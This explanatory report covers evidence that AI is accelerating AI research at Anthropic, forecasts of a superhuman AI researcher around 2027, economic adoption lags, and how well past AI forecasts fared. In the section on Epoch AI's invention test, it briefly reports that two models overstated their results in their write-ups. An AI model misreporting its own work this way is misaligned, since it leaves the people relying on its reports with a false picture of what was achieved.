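The most detailed evidence on whether such a loop has begun comes from a single company, Anthropic. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR studied how much AI was speeding up research there. METR's team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free for the work.

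Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the team saw benchmark scores for unreleased models but did not try the models themselves. The team dated each model by when most Anthropic employees could use it, since a model can speed up research long before the public sees it.

Most of the team concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence for this is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

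| Estimate | Pace compared with March 2024–October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Index, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5–2.8) |
| Index, other choices of analysis | 1.1–2.9 times |
| Index, with models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

A steeper slope on this index means the growth rate has risen. But the 95% interval understates the uncertainty, because it covers only errors in the models' scores. The estimate also depends on the assumed distribution of task difficulty, and Brinsa reports that most of the alternatives METR tried fitted the data about equally well.

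METR gives two possible reasons why the figure is lower when all developers are included. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. A slow stretch before late 2025 could also make the later pace look more unusual than it was.

Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the scores of public models alone could reflect a single jump at Claude Mythos followed by a return to the old pace. The internal scores of unreleased models make a lasting speed-up more likely.

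METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. It attributes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI, with substantial uncertainty, and thinks other factors were important in late 2025. If so, AI replaced other factors as the main cause within a year while progress stayed fast. That is possible, but readers cannot see METR's reasons for believing it.

Anthropic's researchers did not agree on the cause either. One told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to implement, but now tried far more ideas with AI's help. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Researchers also described early "signs of life" in autonomous work, but METR found that AI working without people could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training.

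Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not public, and it removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to protect confidential information that could help other developers go faster. Bot Mutiny says the redacted material included estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR acknowledges that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so access to it might not have settled the matter.

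Anthropic's own estimate was similar. In August it said publicly that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version's central estimate was just below 2, according to Brinsa, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) describes it as plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The agreement between the two estimates only modestly supports either, since both rely on Anthropic's data.

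### From doubled progress to a tenfold speed-up

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than a factor of two. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) estimates the size of that speedup. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted material.

She estimates *serial labour acceleration*, or labour uplift. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* defines a fourfold uplift as AI helping the company as much as if every technical employee could work four hours for each hour that passes, without getting tired. This is better than having four times as many employees, who would have to coordinate and would duplicate some of each other's work.

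| Quantity | Cotra's estimate | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Overall progress | 2 times the old pace | METR's central estimate is right and AI is the cause |
| Software progress | 2–3 times | Training compute kept growing at its old pace |
| Labour uplift needed at first | 4–9 times | Labour and experiment compute matter equally, and experiment compute stayed on trend |
| Labour uplift needed now | about 10 times | Faster progress has used up easy ideas sooner |

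The first step follows from Cotra's use of effective compute to measure capability. Training compute and software multiply, so their growth rates add. If software supplies half of total growth, doubling the total growth rate through software alone requires software to improve three times as fast. If it supplies two-thirds, 2.5 times is enough. Cotra widens the range to 2–3 times because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.

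Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, and AI assistance does not directly provide any. If software progress is proportional to the square root of labour times the square root of experiment compute, tripling progress through labour alone takes nine times as much labour.

The last step follows from β in the feedback equation. Before AI helped much, growth in staff and computing power was enough to offset the rising difficulty of research. When progress is twice as fast, difficulty also rises faster, but hiring continues at about the old rate. AI's contribution therefore has to keep growing just to maintain that pace. Cotra's figure of about ten for October 2026 is a judgement about how far this has gone, and she says a substantially higher or lower figure is plausible.

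Small changes in the first row lead to large changes in the later rows. With METR's figure of 1.4 for all developers, the same reasoning gives an initial labour uplift of about 2.6 to 3.2, and with a threefold pace, which would not have surprised METR, the uplift is 16 to 25.

Kwa's estimate looks much lower, but it covers only software progress. Using Greenblatt's weights, he calculates that doubling the pace of research and development takes a labour uplift of about 3.5 (3.5^0.55 is about 2). Cotra's target also includes training compute, which has not sped up, so software progress would have to more than double to meet it.

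Some direct evidence on uplift comes from informal polls in October, in which Anthropic's staff estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work, close to Cotra's ten. But they voted with emoji reactions on Slack, and METR treats the result as very loose evidence. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) had already found that a staff survey provided little evidence about risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing.

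Counts of code are more objective but harder to interpret. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that its engineers produced eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, but warned that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa converts the figure into an uplift of 8^0.5, or about 2.8, by assuming that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI did not help with anything else. The uplift stays between 2.75 and 2.91 across the assumptions he considers plausible about how well code can substitute for other research work.

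Lower-quality or longer code would reduce the estimate. If AI writes 1.83 times as many lines for the same function, as an earlier METR experiment tentatively suggests, the uplift falls to about two. Kwa's best guess is 2.5, which covers only coding and an earlier period than Cotra's estimate. Even so, an increase from 2.5 to 10 by October would be extraordinarily fast, so at least one of the two estimates is probably far off.

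### Experiment compute

Extra computing power for experiments could explain part of the acceleration without such a large uplift. METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power used to train models, but not in that used for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that Anthropic almost certainly increased its computing power for experiments, because more productive researchers can make better use of it.

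Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, concludes that AI accounts for less than half of the speed-up once the extra experiments are counted. Under Greenblatt's weights, doubling experiment compute relative to its trend multiplies software progress by 2^0.45, or 1.37. Tadepalli calculates that this alone would make overall progress 1.24 times as fast. If labour and experiment compute both rose to 2.5 times their trend, software progress would also be 2.5 times as fast. Labour alone would have to rise to 5.3 times its trend to have the same effect.

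AI still seems to deserve the credit for the past year, since the company bought the extra computing power because AI had made researchers more productive. That argument seems weaker for predicting the next few years, because a company can shift computing power towards experiments only until it has no more to shift. After that, it has to buy more chips.

Tadepalli also doubts that anyone believes what a very large uplift implies. Under Greenblatt's weights, giving up a sevenfold uplift would slow research as much as losing 91% of experiment compute. When OpenAI asked its own researchers about a similar trade, the median researcher said they would give up 30% of the team's computing power, or 40% of its staff, to keep the latest AI rather than go back to GPT-5.2. Tadepalli converts these answers into an uplift of about 1.3, which excludes any help GPT-5.2 already gave. OpenAI may also have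 gained less from AI than Anthropic, but 1.3 is so far below 10 or 12 that differences between the companies seem unlikely to explain the whole gap.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, supports both sides of this argument in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in capabilities, and that the company trained most of its 2026 models with under 10^26 operations. That makes Cotra's first step smaller, because software has to speed up less to double total progress when its share is larger. But Kaplan also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, and progress can depend heavily on compute for experiments even if it depends little on the size of the final training run.

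A shortage of experiment compute would slow the loop less if labour could replace it. The table compares two models that both weight labour at 0.55 and compute at 0.45, and hold compute constant. In the first, Greenblatt's formula, labour can always make up for missing compute. In the second, labour and compute are stronger complements, and software progress is 1/(0.55/labour + 0.45/compute).

| Increase in labour | Software progress, Greenblatt's formula | Software progress, stronger complements |
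|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.5 times | 1.4 times |
| 10 times | 3.5 times | 2.0 times |
| 100 times | 12.6 times | 2.2 times |

The models give similar forecasts for a doubling of labour but very different ones for full automation. Under the second model, progress could never exceed 2.2 times its old pace without more experiment compute, however many AI researchers there were. That limit is below the 2.5 to 3 times that Cotra's first step initially gives. If METR's central estimate is right, then either labour can replace compute better than the second model allows, or extra experiments accounted for some of the speedup.

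Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR looked for bottlenecks that would prevent further acceleration over the next year and found no obvious ones. Anthropic redacted the details, so outsiders cannot tell how thoroughly METR could test for a shortage of experiment compute.

### Invention and execution

Faster coding and monitoring can speed up research for a while, but AI development can run without people only if AI also has good ideas. Epoch AI tested this in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026). It asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen, and gave them a budget of thousands of dollars for experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both overstated their results in their write-ups.

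Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the task. They already knew of the human method, so their results are weaker evidence about whether AI can invent such a method. The test covers only one method, and failing to match a good human idea in one attempt does not show that AI rarely has useful ideas. But the result is hard to reconcile with the view that AI could already replace Anthropic's researchers, and it fits METR's finding that AI mostly helps people do research.

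OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) shows quick but uneven progress on more routine work. In October, agents completed an estimated 46% of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models. Researchers chose which tasks to hand over, so the success rate could understate progress if they now delegate harder ones.

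Uneven abilities limit the speed-up even when the average is high. Suppose AI can do half of the work in a research project instantly but cannot speed up the other half, and neither half can replace the other. The project then goes at most twice as fast. The next large gain has to come from the second half, which may well include choosing what to try. AI's progress on the first half is weak evidence of when it will be able to do the second.

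Tadepalli points to Google DeepMind as further evidence against a decisive feedback loop. Its published results on automating research look more like OpenAI's than like what METR describes at Anthropic, but its recent public models have almost caught up with those of its rivals. If progress depended mainly on having the best internal AI, a trailing company should have fallen further behind. But Google DeepMind may have made up for weaker AI assistance with more computing power or good ideas, so its progress is stronger evidence against one company pulling far ahead than against AI speeding up research.

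### One measurement and several dates

Five days after METR published its assessment, the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, brought its forecasts forward. The main event it forecasts is the arrival of a *superhuman AI researcher*, roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) interpret METR's figures to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7 in November. Attributing 80% of a doubling to AI gives about the same number, since 2^0.8 is 1.74.

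They then used several methods to date the superhuman AI researcher.

| Method | Type of extrapolation | Date |
|---|---|---|
| AI's "research taste", or skill in choosing what to investigate | Linear, at the recent pace | July or September 2027 |
| Shares of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Continuation of the recent trend | Late 2027 |
| Extra research speed-up from each point on the capabilities index | Linear rise in the growth factor per point | July or December 2027 |
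| Labour uplift as reported by staff | Exponential | Mid-2028 |
| Toy model by the researcher Tom Davidson | Feedback loop, assuming that better software alone can sustain an explosion | Sometime in 2027 |
| AI Futures Model, matched to a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | Feedback loop | February 2027 (median) |
| The same, also matched to a 1.2-fold speed-up in May 2026 | Feedback loop | Later than February 2027 |

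The feedback model gives February 2027, while the linear extrapolation of research taste gives July or September. They differ partly because only the feedback model lets further automation speed up progress. But the feedback model also usually assumes that AI already had better research taste in September 2026, matching a typical researcher in the median case, which would bring the date forward whatever the shape of the curve.

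The exponential extrapolation gives the latest date, mid-2028, even though exponential growth eventually overtakes linear growth. It tracks a different quantity, with its own starting point and target, so the type of growth curve alone doesn't show whether a forecast is early. Lifland and colleagues think an exponential may be too conservative here, but they also think staff may exaggerate how much AI helps them.

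All the dates in the table fall within about a year and a half of each other, as one would expect if the target is only a few doublings away. For a distant event, the growth laws would give much more widely spread dates. The new estimate of the current pace mattered more than the choice of growth law, since even a linear extrapolation of the recent pace now gives 2027. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported dates only slightly earlier than before. At that time, Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of anyone on the team, gave a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. By November, everyone who took part in the update thought it would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed progress.

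Lifland and colleagues' August model had given METR's result very little chance, with even Kokotajlo's version putting less than 4% on a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November 2026. A surprise that large could mean that the model was wrong, but it should also raise doubts about the measurement. Adjusting the model to match 1.7 assumes that most of the error was in the model, even though METR's range runs from 1.3 to 3 and outsiders cannot check its attribution of the speed-up to AI. If AI caused only half of a doubling, the speed-up due to AI would be about 1.4. Lifland and colleagues looked for the fault in their model but reached no firm conclusion, and they warn that their quickly written update may contain errors.

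In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees that the new evidence points to earlier dates, but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

Lifland and colleagues also give a 35–65% chance that AI will surpass top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Tadepalli objects that METR's assessment provides no evidence about this second step. People who expect it to take longer often argue that AI will need data from fields outside AI research, and that collecting it will take time even if AI research is fully automated. Someone with that view could accept every figure in METR's assessment and still expect decades to pass before AI outperforms experts in most other work.

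## How long after a capability exists does it transform the economy?

Even AI that outperformed experts at most work would change the economy only as people and firms put it to use. A forecast of its economic effects therefore has to estimate both when the capability will arrive and how long the effects will take to follow. However fast capabilities improve, the full lag is added to the arrival date. If AI reaches some threshold in 2028 and the effects take 30 years, they arrive in 2058, and a two-year error in the first date makes little difference.

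### The electric factory

Electricity is the standard example of a long lag. In 1990, when economists were puzzled that computers had done so little for productivity, the economic historian Paul David pointed out in "The Dynamo and the Computer" (a dynamo is an electric generator) that electricity had once been just as disappointing. Light bulbs were available by 1879, and New York and London had generating stations by 1881, according to History News Network. Yet in 1900 only 3% of homes had electric lighting, and electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in factories, according to Faster, Please!'s *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*.

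Buying electric motors was not enough, because factory owners had designed their buildings for steam. One huge engine drove a whole production line through shafts and belts that all ran at the same speed, so factories were built several floors high around the engine, and machines went where they could get power. Replacing the steam engine with a large electric motor left the shafts, belts and layout unchanged, and Antoine Buteau's *New technologies take time to reach the productivity stats* reports that it brought almost no measurable gain.

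The gains came with "unit drive", in which each machine had its own small motor. Factories no longer needed overhead shafts, so they could be lighter, single-storey buildings, and managers could arrange machines in the order that materials moved through them. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, find that productivity growth in US manufacturing sped up markedly only after the First World War, and attribute this to the new kind of factory. That was almost 40 years after the first generating stations opened. Reorganisation accounts for only part of the delay, because motors also had to improve and power networks had to expand.

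### Have adoption lags shortened?

Electricity might be an unusually slow case. Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries and found that countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention on average. The lag varied a lot between technologies and countries, and newer technologies spread faster. *How do new technologies diffuse*, a working paper from WIPO, extends the method to 31 technologies, including recent ones in computing and clean energy, and 139 countries. It finds an average lag of 41 years and also concludes that lags have declined. (The drop from 45 to 41 is not itself a measure of the decline, since the samples differ.)

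These averages are a poor estimate of the lag in a leading economy. They include many poor countries that adopted late, which makes them too long. But they measure only the time until a country first adopts a technology, and its firms may take decades more to use it widely.

Wide use of new technologies has not clearly sped up as much as first use. Diego Comin and Martí Mestieri found that poor countries' adoption lags had converged with rich countries', while the intensity of use had diverged (abstract in Marginal Revolution, *If technology has arrived everywhere, why has income diverged?*, 2018). In the WIPO sample, developing economies use a technology about half as intensively as advanced ones. But *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, by Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, found that countries' adoption levels converged three times as fast for technologies developed since 1925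 as for earlier ones. This history supports a shorter lag for AI than for electricity, but not a lag of only a year or two.

### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor applied this history to AI in 2025, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. By "normal" they don't mean minor, since they count electricity and the internet as normal. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, because three processes run at different speeds:

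- *Invention* produces new methods and capabilities, such as large language models.
- *Innovation* turns them into products that people and businesses can use.
- *Adoption and diffusion* bring those products into everyday work, which then has to change around them.

Different things limit the speed of each stage. A model that does well on a benchmark may still make a poor product. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, which examines Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, observes that the easier a task is to measure, the less it tends to resemble complex professional work. Once a good product exists, people have to learn to use it. Changes that require many people to act together, such as new laws or reformed institutions, are the slowest and least predictable. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of air traffic control, which still relies on mid-20th-century technology even though the drawbacks are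 plain.

A September 2025 guide in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology expects slow effects "even if capabilities continue to advance rapidly", so a surprisingly good or bad new model should not change anyone's mind about this view. The newsletter also reports that AI often speeds up parts of a job that earlier technology had already made quick, while regulation or another outside constraint holds back the rest. In law and science, it adds, rivals may use the extra productivity mainly to compete harder with each other, with little benefit to anyone else.

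Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish deployment from diffusion. A company can release a new model to hundreds of millions of people overnight, whereas a household in the 1990s had to buy a computer before it could go online. They think that not having to buy new hardware has probably made diffusion only slightly faster. Almost a year after reasoning models came to ChatGPT, less than 1% of its users used them on any given day.

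*AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that slow early effects do not show that AI will keep following the pattern of older technologies. This seems right, because AI may improve a great deal during the lag. A firm that takes ten years to reorganise around AI would end up with far more capable systems than it started with, and some of them might need much less reorganisation.

Narayanan and Kapoor allow for a break of this kind. Their guide said that AI developers were nowhere close to AI that improves itself, but that their thesis was more likely to be wrong if developers got there. In the July keynote *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) defends the framework "unless and until there is some future discontinuity". METR's later finding that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before makes "nowhere close" look too confident. The finding does not test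 their main claim, which is about the economy outside the laboratory.

### Output and its weakest link

Economists reach a similar conclusion for a different reason. Even if every firm adopted AI at once, the tasks it could not do would hold back output. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) calls these tasks "weak links". How much they limit output depends on the *elasticity of substitution*, σ, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. If σ is below 1, every task is essential, and even an infinite amount of one task leaves output finite.

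Suppose machines became infinitely productive at tasks that make up a share *s* of the economy's costs, and nothing else changed. Output would then be multiplied by

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

The table applies the formula to software, to half of all paid labour (roughly the work someone could do remotely at a computer) and to almost the whole economy.

| Share of costs automated | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
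|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (software) | 1.01 times | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
| One third (cognitive work) | 1.19 times | 1.5 times | 3.4 times |
| 95% | 3.6 times | 20 times | 8,000 times |

Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.3. On that assumption, free and unlimited cognitive work would raise output by less than a fifth, a large gain but not explosive growth. The result is very sensitive to σ, though, and σ could well be higher over longer periods, as firms find ways to do without scarce inputs.

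The formula also treats people whose work has been automated as idle. If all the labour and capital released in the middle row moved to the remaining two-thirds of the economy and were equally productive there, output would be about 1.78 times its old level at σ = 0.3, instead of 1.19. Much of the gain from automation may therefore depend on people changing jobs, which takes time.

To estimate dates, Jones and Tonetti built a model in which automation produces more ideas and ideas produce more automation. They ran it under two assumptions about how fast machines improve.

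| | Machines improve as in US business since 1950 | All machines improve as in the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Machines' yearly improvement over people's | 3.6 percentage points | 9.5 percentage points |
| Growth in income per person at the start (2020) | 2% | 4.2% |
| Later growth | 2.5% in 2075 | over 6% in 2030, almost 10% in 2040 |
| Infinite income | Not this century | Around 2060, if machines can do every task |

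In the slower case, income in 2060 is only 13% higher than it would have been if growth had stayed constant. In the faster case, weak links delay the explosion without preventing it. Jones and Tonetti find that income becomes infinite after about 40 years in the full model, compared with about 23 in the general growth equation with the same initial growth rate and strength of feedback. If machines can never do some essential tasks, growth eventually falls to the rate at which people get better at them.

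Both sets of dates are shaky. The slower case is set to match the historical record, and the faster case starts at about twice that growth rate, so the faster case is not a forecast from the present pace. The historical estimates also depend on which tasks firms automated each year, which Jones and Tonetti determined by asking ChatGPT's Deep Research tool. If the true rate of automation was half ChatGPT's figure, the estimated advantage of machines in US business falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1.

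Critics mostly dispute how long the weak links will last. Dominic Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes much of the disagreement between the two groups to how seriously they take such bottlenecks. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) responds to a version of the model in which growth reaches 13% by 2040. It predicts at least 30% by then because it expects automation to come earlier. Someone can accept the weak-link formula and still expect very fast growth if they think AI and robots will soon take over nearly all tasks.

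### How far AI had spread by late 2026

AI has reached individuals unusually quickly. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) estimates that close to 53% of the population adopted generative AI within three years of its mass-market launch, faster than the personal computer or the internet. In the United States, 62% of people reported using it by May 2026, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?*

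AI use at work is shallower. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) found that 53% of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year in the third quarter of 2026, but only 16% used it daily. A quarter of US businesses used AI, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). Among computing and publishing firms, the share was above 60%.

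Profits have changed less. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026), 37% of companies reported any effect of AI on their operating profit, no more than before. These surveys cover different groups, so they don't follow the same firms through successive stages. Still, the results fit the history of electricity, which firms bought well before they gained much from it.

User counts can also overstate how much people use AI. Narayanan's presentation in *AI as Normal Technology* cites an earlier estimate that 40% of US adults used generative AI, but that workers used it in only 0.5–3.5% of all work hours. If AI had doubled people's speed during those hours, total output would have risen by at most about 3.5%.

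Revenue is a better measure of total use, because it reflects both the number of customers and how much they buy. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* reports that the major AI companies' combined annualised revenue grew more than tenfold in about two years. Such growth is hard to reconcile with the view that AI is spreading at the pace of older technologies. But revenue measures what customers pay for AI, not what they gain from it. A factory owner in 1900 who replaced a steam engine with an electric motor added to the electrical industry's revenue whether or not the factory became more productive.

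### Can AI shorten its own lag?

AI can help firms adopt it, whereas electric motors could not help redesign a factory. It can write the software that connects it to a firm's systems, teach employees to use it and suggest better ways to organise the work. Firms might hardly need to reorganise to use an AI system that could do everything a remote employee does, since they already know how to take on remote employees. New firms could also build their business around AI from the start.

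These arguments are strongest for work inside a single firm. AI cannot by itself make a regulator approve a drug sooner or persuade a profession to change its rules on liability. So far, adoption has also needed human work. Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 guide describes OpenAI engineers working with the tractor maker John Deere, and directly with farmers, on personalised pesticide advice. If AI is shortening the lag, such projects should need fewer engineers and less time with each new generation of models.

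AI research is the clearest exception to slow adoption. A company that trains a model can use it in its own research immediately, without finding customers or waiting for other industries to reorganise. Narayanan doubts that this will lead to explosive progress. Responding to Anthropic's figures on the share of its research that AI leads, he argues that automating tasks is not the same as making faster progress. He points to software companies where AI writes nearly all the code, but products have come out only moderately faster and the benefit to users is unclear. He expects people to remain essential for the work between tasks, which is hard to specify. METR's evidence on Anthropic suggests that automation can still speed up progress.

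### Which forecasts a long lag would delay

*The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) separates three claims that people with fast timelines often make together: AI will soon automate AI research, this will quickly produce superintelligence, and superintelligence will transform the world very soon after. A long adoption lag directly delays only the transformation, because unprecedented economic growth, much higher living standards and the replacement of most workers all require firms, governments and households to change what they do. A century of scientific discoveries might arrive in a decade, but the factories, treatments and buildings that use them would take longer.

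The lag has little direct effect on when AI automates AI research or becomes superhuman. It does have one indirect effect, because AI companies need money for computing power. If customers gain little and stop increasing their spending, investors may lose patience, and capabilities would then improve more slowly too.

Slow adoption doesn't give people much protection from misuse either. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) argues that weak links slow the benefits of AI but may speed up its risks, because breaking one link can damage the whole chain. Growth requires automating nearly all the essential tasks, but an attacker who used AI to hack the financial system would need only one capability and no one else's cooperation.

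## Have past forecasts been wrong about direction or about timing?

Enough forecasts have now passed their target dates to show whether forecasters are more often wrong about the direction of change or about its timing. A missed date is easy to see, but a wrong direction is harder to prove because the forecaster can always say the change is only late.

### Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 and 2019

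Kurzweil's record is unusually easy to check because he gave years for so many of his predictions. In *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), Stuart Armstrong asked volunteers to judge 172 predictions for 2009 from Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. In 2020, 34 volunteers judged 105 of the book's predictions for 2019 in the same way.

| Predictions | Judges | True or weakly true | False or weakly false |
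|---|---|---|---|
| 172 for 2009 | Nine volunteers | 42% | 46% |
| The same 172 | A second group of volunteers | 30% | 57% |
| 105 for 2019 | 34 volunteers | about 24% | about 65% |

Kurzweil scored his predictions for 2009 far higher, counting 102 of 108 as right in one tally and 127 of 147 in another. Some of the difference comes from vague wording and from deciding what counts as one prediction. For example, he wrote that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel but that local roads would still be mostly conventional. One volunteer judged the first half false and the second true, but only trivially so. The share of true predictions is therefore a poor measure of skill unless someone also scores how surprising each one was.

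Some of Kurzweil's failed predictions came true later, as we would expect if he had the direction right and was merely early. In 2019 most meetings and lessons still took place in person, contrary to two of his predictions, and a year later the pandemic moved many of them online. But his predictions were not all early by the same amount. A commenter on Armstrong's assessment noted in 2020 that speech recognition and translation apps had become usable in ordinary conversation within the last few years, roughly on Kurzweil's schedule, while his carbon-nanotube chips showed no sign of arriving. Every volunteer who judged it rejected his prediction that a fully convincing virtual sense of touch would be widely available by 2019, and it still isn't.

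The commenter had the impression that Kurzweil had overestimated changes in hardware and biology but had done much better on software. Allen and Greaves objected that software would lag behind hardware, which would suggest the reverse.

### Human-level AI, about 20 years away

*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) analysed 95 forecasts of human-level AI made since 1950. Fifteen had already failed, most of them from before the "AI winter", a slump in the field in the 1980s and 1990s. In one of the earliest forecasts, Alan Turing estimated in 1950 that by 2000 machines would have a 30% pass rate on his test, which requires a machine to pass for a person in conversation. Today's chatbots would probably manage that, so Turing seems to have been right about the direction but too early by a decade or more.

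Armstrong and Sotala also tested two popular theories about such forecasts. One is that people expect AI to arrive just before their own deaths, in time to save them. Only 12 of the 55 predictions they could check fell within five years of the forecaster's life expectancy. The other theory, that forecasters always predict AI is about 20 years away, fit the data better, with 34 of the 95 predictions putting it 16 to 25 years ahead.

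Armstrong and Sotala also mistakenly reported that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, explains that they thought a spreadsheet column showed who was an expert, when it actually showed how each forecaster arrived at a date. They agreed. Armstrong then regrouped the sparse data by occupation. Among researchers working specifically on human-level AI, 54% of predictions were for 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% among other AI researchers. Among people who were neither AI researchers nor futurists, only 13% of predictions fell in that range, and half were for more than 75 years ahead.

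Extending a trend to a target gives a calendar date, so the time remaining should shrink as the years pass. If forecasters in every decade answer "about 20 years", they probably aren't extending a trend, whether linear or exponential.

Armstrong and Sotala suggested that the record is also poor because people can estimate how long "grind", their term for known work, will take, but not when somebody will have a new insight. Their example was the Riemann hypothesis. They took its age as a hint that it was probably not on the verge of being solved, and it was proved 14 years later, with AI.

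### Panels and outcomes since 2022

More recent forecasts come from organised panels with fixed questions and deadlines. A 2022 tournament brought together 169 subject experts and *superforecasters*, people with exceptional records of predicting world events. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, both groups underestimated AI. Superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the results that AI systems later achieved on four tests of mathematics, knowledge and reading, while experts had given 24.6%.

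The same people were too hopeful about climate technology. The experts' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 per kilogram, but the actual cost was $7.50. They also expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, 60 times the actual amount. So general caution about new technology can't explain why they underestimated AI.

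Since 2025 the institute has also run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), in which 339 experts from industry, universities and policy answer monthly surveys alongside superforecasters and members of the public (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares the panel's answers and several other forecasts with what had happened by October 2026. Todd forecast for the panel himself.

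The table adds results from two more sources. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers the panel's spring survey. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers 421 people, most of whom follow AI closely. Half of the 421 expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. FrontierMath is a benchmark of problems that might take a doctoral student several days, and LiveCodeBench Pro is a coding benchmark.

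| Quantity | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2025 | 40% (the 421 forecasters) | 40.7% |
| FrontierMath, end of 2030 | 75% (experts), 50% (public) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, end of 2026 | 23% (Todd, well above the panel's average) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours (experts), 3.5 (superforecasters), 3 (public) | 3.1 hours by early May 2026 |
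| AI solves a famous open mathematics problem | about 2054 (AI researchers) | September 2026 |
| Share of work assisted by AI, end of 2025 | 4% (most of the panel) | 5.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | $16 billion (the 421 forecasters) | $30.4 billion |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

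Nearly all of these forecasts got the direction right but expected progress to be slower than it was. The timing error depends on how far ahead people were forecasting. The three companies' revenue grew about 4.8-fold in 2025, so if growth was steady, it passed $16 billion about five months before the deadline. FrontierMath scores passed the experts' figure for 2030 more than four years early.

Forecasters also got several things right. The 421 forecasters came close on most benchmarks for 2025, and overestimated one, a test of fixing software bugs (88% predicted, 80.9% actual). Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and there have been none. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checked predictions about 32 milestones from a survey of 352 AI researchers six years earlier, and judged their overall sense of the pace "just right".

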